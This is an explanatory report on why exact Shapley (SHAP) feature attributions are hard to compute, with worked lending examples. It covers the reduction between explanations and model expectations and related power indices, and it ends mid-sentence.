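# The Computational Complexity of Exact Shapley Value Explanations

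## What is an exact Shapley explanation, and what does it mean for one to be hard to compute?

A Shapley explanation divides a single prediction of a machine learning model among the model's input features, assigning each feature a number. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for splitting a joint profit among players whose contributions depend on who else is present. Machine learning researchers later applied the rule by treating features as the players and the prediction as the profit. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee coined the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, in 2017, and much of the literature now calls the numbers SHAP scores.

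*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) gives a typical example, in which an automated system rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know what counted against them. A Shapley explanation gives a number for each feature, such as income or existing debt. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it.

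Computing Shapley scores directly from the definition is slow when a model has many features, because it requires the model's behaviour on every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Some kinds of model have a faster method that still gives the exact scores. For others, researchers have proved that no fast exact method exists if certain standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, so users have to estimate the scores by random sampling.

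### The formula

Suppose a model $f$ takes $n$ features, and we want to explain its prediction $f(x)$ for the input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. The method requires a value function $v$, which assigns to every subset $S$ of $N$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ then changes the value by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

That change can vary a great deal with $S$. If two features carry the same information, whichever joins first brings a large change and the other brings none. Shapley's rule gets rid of the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the features could join:

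$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi(i))\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orderings of the features, and $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$.

Many orderings put the same set $S$ in front of $i$. The members of $S$ can stand in $|S|!$ different orders ahead of it, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ features can stand in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders behind it. Collecting the equal terms turns the permutation form into the subset form:

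$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair. The weights add up to 1 for any number of features, so a score is a weighted average of the changes a feature brings.

The scores also have a fixed total, a property that game theorists call efficiency:

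$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

This follows from the permutation form. In any ordering, the features join one at a time and the value goes from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so the successive changes sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley values average these changes over all orderings, so they have the same sum. If the model's output for an applicant is 0.9 and $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average output of 0.6, the applicant's scores sum to 0.3.

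Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, note a further property, linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Only the Shapley value satisfies all of a short list of properties that includes efficiency and linearity, which is a large part of its appeal. But this uniqueness holds for a given $v$ and doesn't help in choosing one.

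### Three value functions

Most models need a value for every feature to produce an output, so "the output when only $S$ is available" has no obvious meaning. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three conventions for defining it. Here, $Z$ is a random member of the population, $x_S$ denotes the values of $x$ on the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$.

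The conditional value function averages the model's output over those members of the population who agree with $x$ on $S$:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big(f(Z)\mid Z_S=x_S\big)$$

The interventional value function keeps $x_S$ and fills in the other features from a random member of the whole population, whether or not that person resembles $x$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big(f(x_S;Z_{\bar S})\big)$$

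The baseline value function needs no population. It fills the gaps from one fixed reference input $r$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S})$$

A small example shows how far these can differ. Suppose a lender has ten applicants. Four have a steady income and own a home, four have neither, one has only the income and one has only the home. The model outputs 1 (approve) for anyone with a steady income and 0 for everyone else, so home ownership has no effect on its output. Take an applicant who has both, and let the reference input for the baseline version be an applicant who has neither.

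| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v$(income) | $v$(home) | $v$(both) | Score of income | Score of home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional value for home ownership is 0.8 because four of the five home owners have a steady income. Two features have two orderings, so the conditional score of income is the average of $1-0.5$ and $1-0.8$, which is 0.35. Home ownership gets the average of $0.8-0.5$ and $1-1$, which is 0.15, although the model does not use it.

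Whether that 0.15 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Learning that an applicant owns a home does give someone better grounds to expect an approval, and the conditional score reflects this. The zero is more useful to someone who wants to know which inputs the model responds to. The baseline scores instead compare this applicant with one particular other person.

An interventional score is the average of the baseline scores when the reference input is drawn at random from the population. In the example, income scores 0 for the half of possible references that already have a steady income and 1 for the other half, so its interventional score is 0.5.

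The conditional and interventional versions are equal when the features are independent, because knowing $x_S$ then gives no information about the other features. Averaging over people who match $x$ on $S$ therefore gives the same number as averaging over everyone. If home owners in the example were as likely as other applicants to have a steady income, $v$(home) would be 0.5 in both rows.

The distinction matters in practice because theoretical work and software have often used different versions. Van den Broeck and colleagues follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which is conditional. Marzouk and colleagues point out that two widely used algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute interventional values. When features are dependent, a theorem about one version may not hold for the other, and a fast exact method may exist for only one of them.

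### What goes in, and what counts as fast

The input to the problem of computing a Shapley explanation has three parts: an encoding of the model, a description of the distribution (or of the reference input, in the baseline case), and the instance $x$. The encoding of a decision tree, which is a flowchart of tests that ends in predictions, lists the tests and the predictions. The encoding of a linear regression lists the coefficients. A product distribution, in which all features are independent, can be described with one probability per feature when the features are binary. Describing an empirical distribution, which gives every row of a data set equal weight, requires the whole data set.

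Van den Broeck and colleagues also assume that every feature has finitely many possible values, that all numerical parameters are fractions, which have a finite length, and that the model's output on a complete input is quick to compute. The last assumption means that any difficulty comes from computing the explanation.

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of $L$ bits stays below some fixed power of $L$. Doubling the input's length multiplies a step count of $L^3$ by eight, but squares a step count of $2^L$. Polynomial time is a generous definition of "fast", since $L^{20}$ steps also qualifies, but it does not depend on the make of the computer.

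Whether the problem is hard depends on how the model is encoded. If we describe a model on $n$ binary features by a table of its output on all $2^n$ inputs, the table is exponentially long in $n$, and plain enumeration runs in time polynomial in the table's length. Hardness results are interesting because real models are compact, so a formula or network of modest size can specify the output on all $2^n$ inputs.

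Van den Broeck and colleagues distinguish computing the scores of all features from deciding whether a given feature's score exceeds a threshold $t$. With $t=0$, the latter means deciding whether the feature pushed the prediction up.

Anyone who has the score can answer the threshold question with one comparison. Conversely, anyone who can answer threshold questions can find the score by binary search, repeatedly asking whether it exceeds the midpoint of its possible range and discarding the half that the answer excludes. For a model with yes-or-no outputs and a product distribution, the score is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have polynomially many digits, so polynomially many questions determine it exactly. If computing the score is hard in that setting, so is answering the threshold question. The threshold version matters mainly because several standard complexity classes contain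 only yes-or-no questions.

### A long sum is not yet a hard problem

Computing Shapley values directly from the definition requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets $S$ of the features. Each $v(S)$ takes one run of the model in the baseline version, but in the other versions it is an average over ways of filling in the features outside $S$. If the features are binary, each one is either held at its value in $x$, filled in with 0 or filled in with 1, so these averages involve $3^n$ combinations in all.

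| Features | Subsets ($2^n$) | Combinations ($3^n$) | Time for $3^n$ model runs at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 50 | about $1.1\times10^{15}$ | about $7.2\times10^{23}$ | about 23 billion years |

Even the baseline version, with its single run per subset, would take some 36 years for 50 features at that speed.

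It is tempting to conclude that exact explanations are hopeless beyond a few dozen features. But the table describes one method, and a poor method proves nothing about the problem. Linear regression is the standard counterexample. Let $f(z)=b+\sum_j w_j z_j$, and use the interventional value function. Then

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\,\mathbb{E}(Z_j)$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, exactly one term changes, from $w_i\mathbb{E}(Z_i)$ to $w_ix_i$. The change is the same for every $S$, so the average over all subsets is simply

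$$\phi_i=w_i\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}(Z_i)\big)$$

Once the averages are available, scoring fifty features takes fifty subtractions and fifty multiplications. The lending model above can be written as a linear regression with weight 1 on income and 0 on home ownership, and the formula reproduces its interventional scores of $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$ for income and 0 for home ownership.

A claim of hardness has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it can't be checked one algorithm at a time. Complexity theorists instead show that an efficient algorithm for the new problem would also give one for older problems that nobody has been able to solve efficiently.

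### P, NP, coNP and #P

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the difference between finding and checking an answer with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the candidates.

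The central example of an NP problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true. Such a formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and an assignment of truth values that makes it true is the evidence for "yes". The class coNP contains the problems with easily checked evidence for "no". Deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment is a coNP problem, because one assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

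#P (pronounced "sharp P") replaces "is there a solution?" with "how many solutions are there?". Its central problem is to count the assignments that make a formula true. Logicians call such an assignment a model of the formula, so the task goes by the name of model counting, and the word has nothing to do with machine learning models here. The formula ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$ is true under five of its eight assignments: the four with $x_3$ true, and one more with $x_3$ false and the other two variables true. A formula can also serve as a classifier that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest. Five accepted inputs out of eight then mean an average output of 5/8 when all inputs are equally likely.

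Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of several ANDs, and any AND that doesn't contradict itself gives a satisfying assignment. Counting all the satisfying assignments is #P-hard, a fact Arenas and colleagues use, because the ANDs can overlap. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gives another example, Leslie Valiant's theorem that computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant without the minus signs, is as hard as any problem in #P. Fortnow also recalls Toda's later theorem that the whole polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes with NP and coNP near the bottom, reduces to #P.

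A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method for solving A that can call a solver for B, known as an oracle, any number of times within its time limit. If B has a fast algorithm, then A has one too. A problem is #P-hard when every problem in #P reduces to it, and NP-hardness and coNP-hardness are defined in the same way.

To prove that Shapley explanations are hard to compute for some class of models, one shows how to count satisfying assignments using a Shapley solver. A reduction in the opposite direction, from Shapley scores to counting, would only show that computing the scores is no harder than counting.

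Hardness also describes the worst case over a whole class of models. It rules out a single fast algorithm that works for every model in the class, but the scores for a particular network with a convenient structure may still be quick to compute.

### The assumptions underneath

Each hardness theorem of this kind rules out a fast algorithm only if a particular conjecture is true.

A #P-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if, as conjectured, FP differs from #P. FP is the class of functions computable in polynomial time, so the conjecture means that some counting problem in #P has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-hard and coNP-hard problems, the corresponding conjecture is that P differs from NP. Some results on approximation assume that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at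 least 2/3 on every input.

These assumptions differ in strength. Every problem in P is also in BPP, so if NP is not contained in BPP, then P differs from NP. Counting a problem's solutions also shows whether it has any, so if P differs from NP, then FP differs from #P. The #P-hardness results therefore rest on the weakest of these conjectures, and would still rule out polynomial-time algorithms even if P equaled NP, as long as FP differed from #P.

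All three were still unproved in early December 2026. Part of the evidence for them is that many people have tried to find fast algorithms and failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He contrasts this with narrower conjectures, which have no comparable theorem behind them. One example is the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes roughly quadratic time.

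Experts agree more on whether P equals NP than on when a proof will come. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believed P differs from NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote him as feeling that a proof "is not far".

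His optimism followed an advance that Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. It leaves open whether an ordinary computer, which can also manipulate individual bits, can solve #P problems in polynomial time, so the hardness of Shapley explanations still depends on the assumption that it can't.

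A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that deciding satisfiability for formulas built from three-variable clauses takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which makes the result relevant to Shapley explanations. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as a polynomial factor times $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which grows more slowly than any such $2^{cn}$ but faster than every polynomial.

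A #P-hardness theorem therefore still means what it did, but we can no longer safely infer from it that the work must grow like $2^n$. The speed-up does not automatically carry over to other hard problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into three-variable clauses creates too many variables. The speed-up also has no effect in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the original paper's parameters that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

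## Why is explaining a prediction as hard as computing the model's average output?

If a model's features are independent, a fast method for computing its average output gives a fast method for computing its Shapley explanations, and vice versa. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this in a paper released in 2020, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021 and expanded for a journal in 2022. This is useful because an average is much simpler to study than a Shapley score, and computer scientists already knew for many kinds of model whether the average was easy to compute.

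The theorem compares two problems for a fixed model $f$ whose features have finitely many values. The expectation problem is to compute $\mathbb{E}(f(Z))$, the model's average output, given a product distribution. The explanation problem is to compute the scores of all features, given a product distribution and an instance $x$. Each problem reduces to the other in polynomial time. The conditional and interventional value functions agree when features are independent, so the theorem covers both.

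### From explanations to averages

One direction takes a single line. By efficiency, the scores sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, which here is $f(x)-\mathbb{E}(f(Z))$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(f(Z))=f(x)-\sum_{i}\phi_i$$

Anyone who has all the scores can run the model once on $x$, subtract, and obtain the average.

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) had already used this argument in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* to prove the first #P-hardness result for Shapley explanations. Their proof uses formulas that are an AND of clauses of the form ($x_i$ OR $x_j$), with no negations. Counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard. Let each of the $n$ variables independently be 1 with probability 1/2, and explain the output for the input with all variables equal to 1, which satisfies every clause. The Shapley values $\phi_i$ then sum to 1 minus the average output.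 Since the average output is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, the number of satisfying assignments is $2^n(1-\sum_i\phi_i)$.

For instance, ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) has five satisfying assignments out of eight. The Shapley scores of its three variables must sum to 3/8, and someone who knew only those scores could recover the number of satisfying assignments.

This shows that computing an explanation is at least as hard as computing the model's average output. The second half of the theorem shows that it is also no harder, even though the definition of a score involves a separate average for every subset of the features.

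### From averages to explanations

Suppose for now that every feature is 0 or 1. We can assume that the instance $x$ has the value 1 everywhere, because swapping a feature's labels 0 and 1 doesn't materially change the problem. We number the $n+1$ features from 0 to $n$ and write $p_i$ for the probability that feature $i$ equals 1. We want to find the score of feature 0 using a solver for the expectation problem.

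The weight of a subset in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so we can group the subsets $S$ of $\{1,\dots,n\}$ by size:

$$\phi_0=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\,D_k,\qquad D_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\big(v(S\cup\{0\})-v(S)\big)$$

Only $n+1$ unknown numbers $D_k$ remain, although each one is still a sum over many subsets.

Next, split the model in two. Let $f_1$ be the model with feature 0 fixed at 1, and $f_0$ the model with feature 0 fixed at 0. For a function $g$ of the other $n$ features, write $\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$ for its average when the features in $S$ equal 1 and the rest are random. If we know that feature 0 equals 1, the value is $\mathbb{E}(f_1\mid S)$. If we don't, it is a mixture of $\mathbb{E}(f_1\mid S)$ with weight $p_0$ and $\mathbb{E}(f_0\mid S)$ with weight $1-p_0$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

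$$v(S\cup\{0\})-v(S)=(1-p_0)\big(\mathbb{E}(f_1\mid S)-\mathbb{E}(f_0\mid S)\big)$$

It is therefore enough to find, for $g=f_1$ and for $g=f_0$, the totals

$$v_k=\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$$

for every size $k$ from 0 to $n$. The solver computes plain averages and knows nothing about subsets. But it accepts any product distribution, and the proof exploits this freedom. Pick a number $z\ge 0$, raise each probability from $p_i$ to $(p_i+z)/(1+z)$, and write $\mathbb{E}_z(g)$ for the average of $g$ under the new probabilities. Then

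$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k v_k=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z(g)$$

To see why, imagine tossing a separate coin for each feature, with probability $z/(1+z)$ of heads. On heads, set the feature to 1. On tails, draw it from its original distribution. The feature ends up as 1 with probability

$$\frac{z}{1+z}+\frac{1}{1+z}\,p_i=\frac{p_i+z}{1+z}$$

which is exactly the raised probability, and the features remain independent. So the average of $g$ under this procedure is $\mathbb{E}_z(g)$.

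We can also compute this average by considering each possible set of heads separately. A particular set $S$ of $k$ features gets heads, and all the others tails, with probability $z^k/(1+z)^n$. Given that outcome, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$. Weighting each of these averages by its probability, summing over all $S$, and multiplying by $(1+z)^n$ gives the identity.

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive the identity algebraically, by swapping the order of a sum over subsets and a sum over inputs. The coin tosses correspond to a later version of the argument, in which Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado mix each feature's distribution with its observed value (*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, 2025).

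The left side of the identity is a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the totals we want. Each call to the solver gives the value of this polynomial at one chosen $z$, and $n+1$ values determine a polynomial of degree $n$. With distinct numbers $z_0,\dots,z_n$, the equations are

$$v_0+z_jv_1+z_j^2v_2+\dots+z_j^nv_n=(1+z_j)^n\,\mathbb{E}_{z_j}(g),\qquad j=0,\dots,n$$

The matrix of this linear system is a Vandermonde matrix, so its determinant is the product of all the differences $z_j-z_i$ with $i<j$. None of these differences is zero, so the system has exactly one solution. If we choose $z_j=j$, all the fractions have polynomially many digits, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time.

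A solver for $f$ also works for $f_1$ and $f_0$, because setting the probability of feature 0 to 1 or 0 has the same effect as fixing the feature at that value. Computing the score of one feature therefore takes $2(n+1)$ calls to the solver, and computing the scores of all $n+1$ features takes $2(n+1)^2$. Van den Broeck and colleagues give $O(n^3)$ as the extra time for solving the linear system.

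The reduction keeps the model fixed and changes only the probabilities, so the equivalence holds for each individual model as well as for whole classes of models.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady income and either own a home or have a guarantor. We can write this rule as $f=x_0$ AND ($x_1$ OR $x_2$), with $x_0$ for income, $x_1$ for the home and $x_2$ for the guarantor. Each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. We want to explain the approval of an applicant who has all three.

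For the score of income, $f_1$ is $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and $f_0$ is always 0, so all the totals of $f_0$ are 0. With $g=f_1$ and $n=2$, three calls to the solver are enough:

| $z$ | Raised probability | $\mathbb{E}_z(g)$ | $(1+z)^2\,\mathbb{E}_z(g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 |

The first row gives $v_0=3/4$. The other two give $v_1+v_2=3$ and $2v_1+4v_2=8$, so $v_1=2$ and $v_2=1$, and the polynomial is

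$$\frac34+2z+z^2$$

This case is small enough to check directly. Knowing either that the applicant owns a home or that they have a guarantor makes $g$ certain to be 1, so each of the two subsets of size 1 contributes 1.

Multiplying the totals by $1-p_0=1/2$ gives $D_0=3/8$, $D_1=1$ and $D_2=1/2$. The Shapley weights for the three sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\phi_0=\frac13\cdot\frac38+\frac16\cdot1+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac{11}{24}$$

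To compute the home's score, we fix $x_1$ at 1, which leaves the model $x_0$, and then at 0, which leaves $x_0$ AND $x_2$. Their polynomials are $\frac12+\frac32z+z^2$ and $\frac14+z+z^2$, respectively. Halving their difference, $\frac14+\frac12z$, gives $D_0=1/8$, $D_1=1/4$ and $D_2=0$. The score is therefore $\frac13\cdot\frac18+\frac16\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$, and by symmetry the guarantor's score is also 1/12.

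The three scores sum to 15/24, or 5/8. The lender approves 3/8 of all applicants, and $1-3/8$ is indeed 5/8.

### Features with more than two values

The proof extends to features with any finite number of values, because a Shapley score depends only on whether each feature matches the instance. If feature $i$ is in $S$, it takes its observed value $x_i$. Otherwise the value function averages over all the feature's possible values. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore replace $f$ with a model with binary inputs that has the same Shapley scores. Its $i$-th input indicates whether feature $i$ equals $x_i$, and its output is the average of $f$ over all inputs with that pattern of matches.

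The last step is to compute averages of the binary model with a solver for $f$. To make feature $i$ match with probability $q_i$, we assign that probability to the value $x_i$ and divide the remaining $1-q_i$ among the other values in their original proportions. For example, if the observed value has probability 0.4 and the other three values have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then setting $z=1$ raises the observed value's probability to $(0.4+1)/2=0.7$ and lowers the others to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

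The coin tosses give the same numbers directly, since the feature takes its observed value half the time and is drawn from its original distribution the other half. Barceló and colleagues prove the identity for finite domains this way, without using a binary model.

### Models with easy averages

The theorem implies that when features are independent, exact Shapley explanations can be computed in polynomial time for any class of models whose average output can be computed in polynomial time. Van den Broeck and colleagues list several such classes.

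Linear regression is the simplest case. Its average output is its output when each feature is set to its mean. As shown earlier, its scores also have a closed formula, so computing them doesn't require the interpolation.

In a decision or regression tree, every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. Because the features are independent, the probability of a path is a product with one factor for each feature tested on it. The average output is the sum over leaves of the leaf's output times the probability of its path. A tree for the lender above could test income first, then the home, then the guarantor. Two paths end in approval, with probabilities $\frac12\cdot\frac12$ and $\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12$, so the average is again 3/8.

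Additive tree ensembles, such as boosted trees and random forests that average their trees' outputs, inherit this property because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An ensemble that takes a majority vote is not additive.

A factorization machine is a linear regression with an added term for each pair of features, where short vectors $u_i$ supply the weights of the pairs:

$$f(z)=b+\sum_i w_iz_i+\sum_{i<j}\langle u_i,u_j\rangle\,z_iz_j$$

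The mean of a product of independent features is the product of their means, so replacing each $z_i$ with its mean again gives the correct average. Van den Broeck and colleagues also include regression circuits, which use graphs to generalize linear regression and already had an efficient averaging algorithm.

The remaining cases are Boolean. The average of a Boolean function under a product distribution is its weighted model count, the sum of the probabilities of its satisfying assignments. Researchers in logic and AI had studied weighted model counting for years, and the theorem extends their results to Shapley explanations.

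One such result concerns formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of ORs. A CNF formula can be represented by a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. If the treewidth stays below a fixed bound, a polynomial-time procedure can turn the formula into a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can merge. Computing the average output then takes one step per node, starting from the ends of the diagram.

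The formula ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) has this kind of structure, because its graph is a chain. We can go along the chain while keeping two numbers, the probability that all clauses so far hold and the latest variable is 1, and the probability that they hold and the latest variable is 0. With all probabilities 1/2, these numbers are 1/2 and 1/2 after $x_1$, then 1/2 and 1/4 after $x_2$, then 3/8 and 1/4 after $x_3$. The last two add up to 5/8, the probability that the formula is true. A chain of a thousand variables would need only a thousand such steps. The formulas in Bertossi and colleagues' hardness proof use the same kind of clause, but their graphs can be arbitrarily complicated.

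Binary decision diagrams belong to a larger tractable class, the deterministic and decomposable circuits. Arenas and colleagues found an algorithm that computes Shapley values for this class without interpolation.

The equivalence also makes it easier to prove that a model is hard to explain, because it is enough to prove that its average output is hard to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues use this to show that logistic regression, despite its simplicity, is #P-hard to explain exactly.

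Standke and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, apply the theorem outside machine learning. They use Shapley scores to measure how much each column's weight matters to the ranking of a table's rows, then mostly study the expected change in the ranking when the weights are random. One measure of change is the number of pairs of rows that swap order. Its expected value is the sum of each pair's probability of swapping, and these probabilities are easy to compute when rows are ranked in ascending order of their largest weighted entry. Another measure is the largest number of places that any row moves. Because this measure is a maximum, it does not split into a sum in the same way, and its expected value is #P-hard to compute for the same ranking rule.

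### What the theorem requires

The proof uses independence when it equates $\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$ with the average after some coins come up heads. Heads fixes a feature's value without changing the distribution of the others. When features are dependent, learning the values in $S$ changes the distribution of the rest, and the equivalence can fail. For example, under an empirical distribution, one pass over the data gives the average of any model, but Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional Shapley scores is #P-hard even for very simple models.

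The solver must also accept changed probabilities. In the worked example, every feature had probability 1/2, but the calls also used 3/4 and 5/6, so a method that computes averages quickly only for the uniform distribution would not be enough. The easy direction has no such requirement, since it recovers the average under the same distribution that the scores use. Therefore, if a model's average output is hard to compute under the uniform distribution, its explanations are also hard to compute under that distribution.

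*From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (Kara, Olteanu and Suciu, 2023) studies the Shapley values of a Boolean function with no distribution, so there are no probabilities to change. Here $v(S)$ is the function's output when the variables in $S$ are 1 and the others are 0. In the terms used in this report, this is a baseline value function with an all-zero reference input. The paper's solver only counts satisfying assignments.

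They get around this by replacing each variable with an OR of $\ell$ fresh variables. Of the $2^\ell$ ways to set the fresh variables, $2^\ell-1$ make the OR true, so the replacement acts like a probability of $1-2^{-\ell}$. If $c_k$ is the number of satisfying assignments of the original function with exactly $k$ variables true, the new function has

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(2^\ell-1)^k\,c_k$$

satisfying assignments. Varying $\ell$ gives another Vandermonde system, which yields the numbers $c_k$, and these are what the Shapley formula needs. For $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and $\ell=2$, the sum is $3\cdot2+9\cdot1=15$ out of 16 assignments, the same 15/16 that appeared above for a probability of 3/4. The price is an extra condition. Kara and colleagues prove their equivalence for classes of functions that remain in the class after such replacements.

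### Other ways of weighting the subsets

The hard direction of the proof barely uses the Shapley weights. Once the numbers $D_k$ are available, they can be combined with any weights at all. Barceló and colleagues build on this observation to treat other power indices, the general name for scores of the form

$$I(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}Q(S)\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a probability distribution over the subsets of the other features. The index is simple if $Q(S)$ depends only on the size of $S$, in which case we can write it as $q_{|S|}$. The Shapley value is simple, and so is the Banzhaf value, which gives all subsets equal weight. For a model with $n$ features, any simple index of one feature takes $2n$ averages.

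The opposite direction is less obvious because most indices lack efficiency. In the lending example, the Banzhaf values are 15/32 for income and 3/32 for each of the other two features. They sum to 21/32 instead of 20/32, so subtracting them from the model's output doesn't give the average. Barceló and colleagues show that computing an index is still at least as hard as computing the average if $q_0>0$, meaning the empty set has positive weight.

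The proof computes the sum of all features' indices at $n$ different values of $z$. These sums give a linear system whose unknowns are the totals of $v(S)$ over subsets of each size. The total for the empty set is the model's average output, and the total for the full set is $f(x)$, which is known, so $n$ unknowns remain. Their coefficients are polynomials in $z$, one for each size $\ell$ from 0 to $n-1$. If $q_0>0$, the polynomial for size $\ell$ has degree exactly $\ell$, so the polynomials are linearly independent and the system can be solved.

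Some condition of this kind is necessary. The marginal value puts all its weight on the largest subset, so it measures what a feature adds when every other feature is known. Computing it requires averaging over only one feature's values, which is easy for any model that is quick to run, even if the model's overall average is hard to compute. In the lending example, the home has a marginal value of 0 because the applicant's guarantor would have been enough. The equivalence does cover an index that puts all its weight on the empty set, which measures what a feature adds on its own. Barceló and colleagues leave open whether some indices with $q_0=0$ are also equivalent to the average.

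A Bernoulli index needs only two averages. Each other feature $j$ joins $S$ independently with some probability $\theta_j$, as in the proof's coin tosses but with fixed probabilities. The Banzhaf value is the case in which every $\theta_j$ is 1/2. The subsets don't have to be separated by size, so the index is the average with feature $i$ fixed at its observed value minus the average with feature $i$ random. For income in the lending example, the home and the guarantor each get probability 3/4, and the two averages are 15/16 and 15/32. Their difference, 15/32, is the Banzhaf value.

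The Shapley value is not a Bernoulli index, but it is an average of them. Let every other feature join with the same probability $t$, compute the index, and average the result over all $t$ between 0 and 1. For income this gives

$$\int_0^1\frac12\Big(1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{4}\Big)dt=\frac{11}{24}$$

as before. This route matters for computing in practice. Solving a Vandermonde system takes polynomial time in exact arithmetic, but with rounded numbers small errors can grow large. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) identifies this weakness in Linear TreeShap, an algorithm for decision trees that inverts a Vandermonde matrix, and replaces the inversion with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which evaluates the integral as a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points $t$.

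The integrand is a polynomial, so quadrature is exact once the number of points exceeds half the polynomial's degree (*QuadraSHAP*, 2026). Two points are enough for the integral above. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports experiments on decision trees in which six points gave acceptable accuracy and more than eight brought no practical improvement. Quadrature does not replace the interpolation step in the proof, because that step relies on exact fractions and the quadrature points are generally irrational, so a computer has to round them.

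Interaction indices score a set of features jointly. For a pair $a,b$, the contribution to a subset $S$ of the other features is

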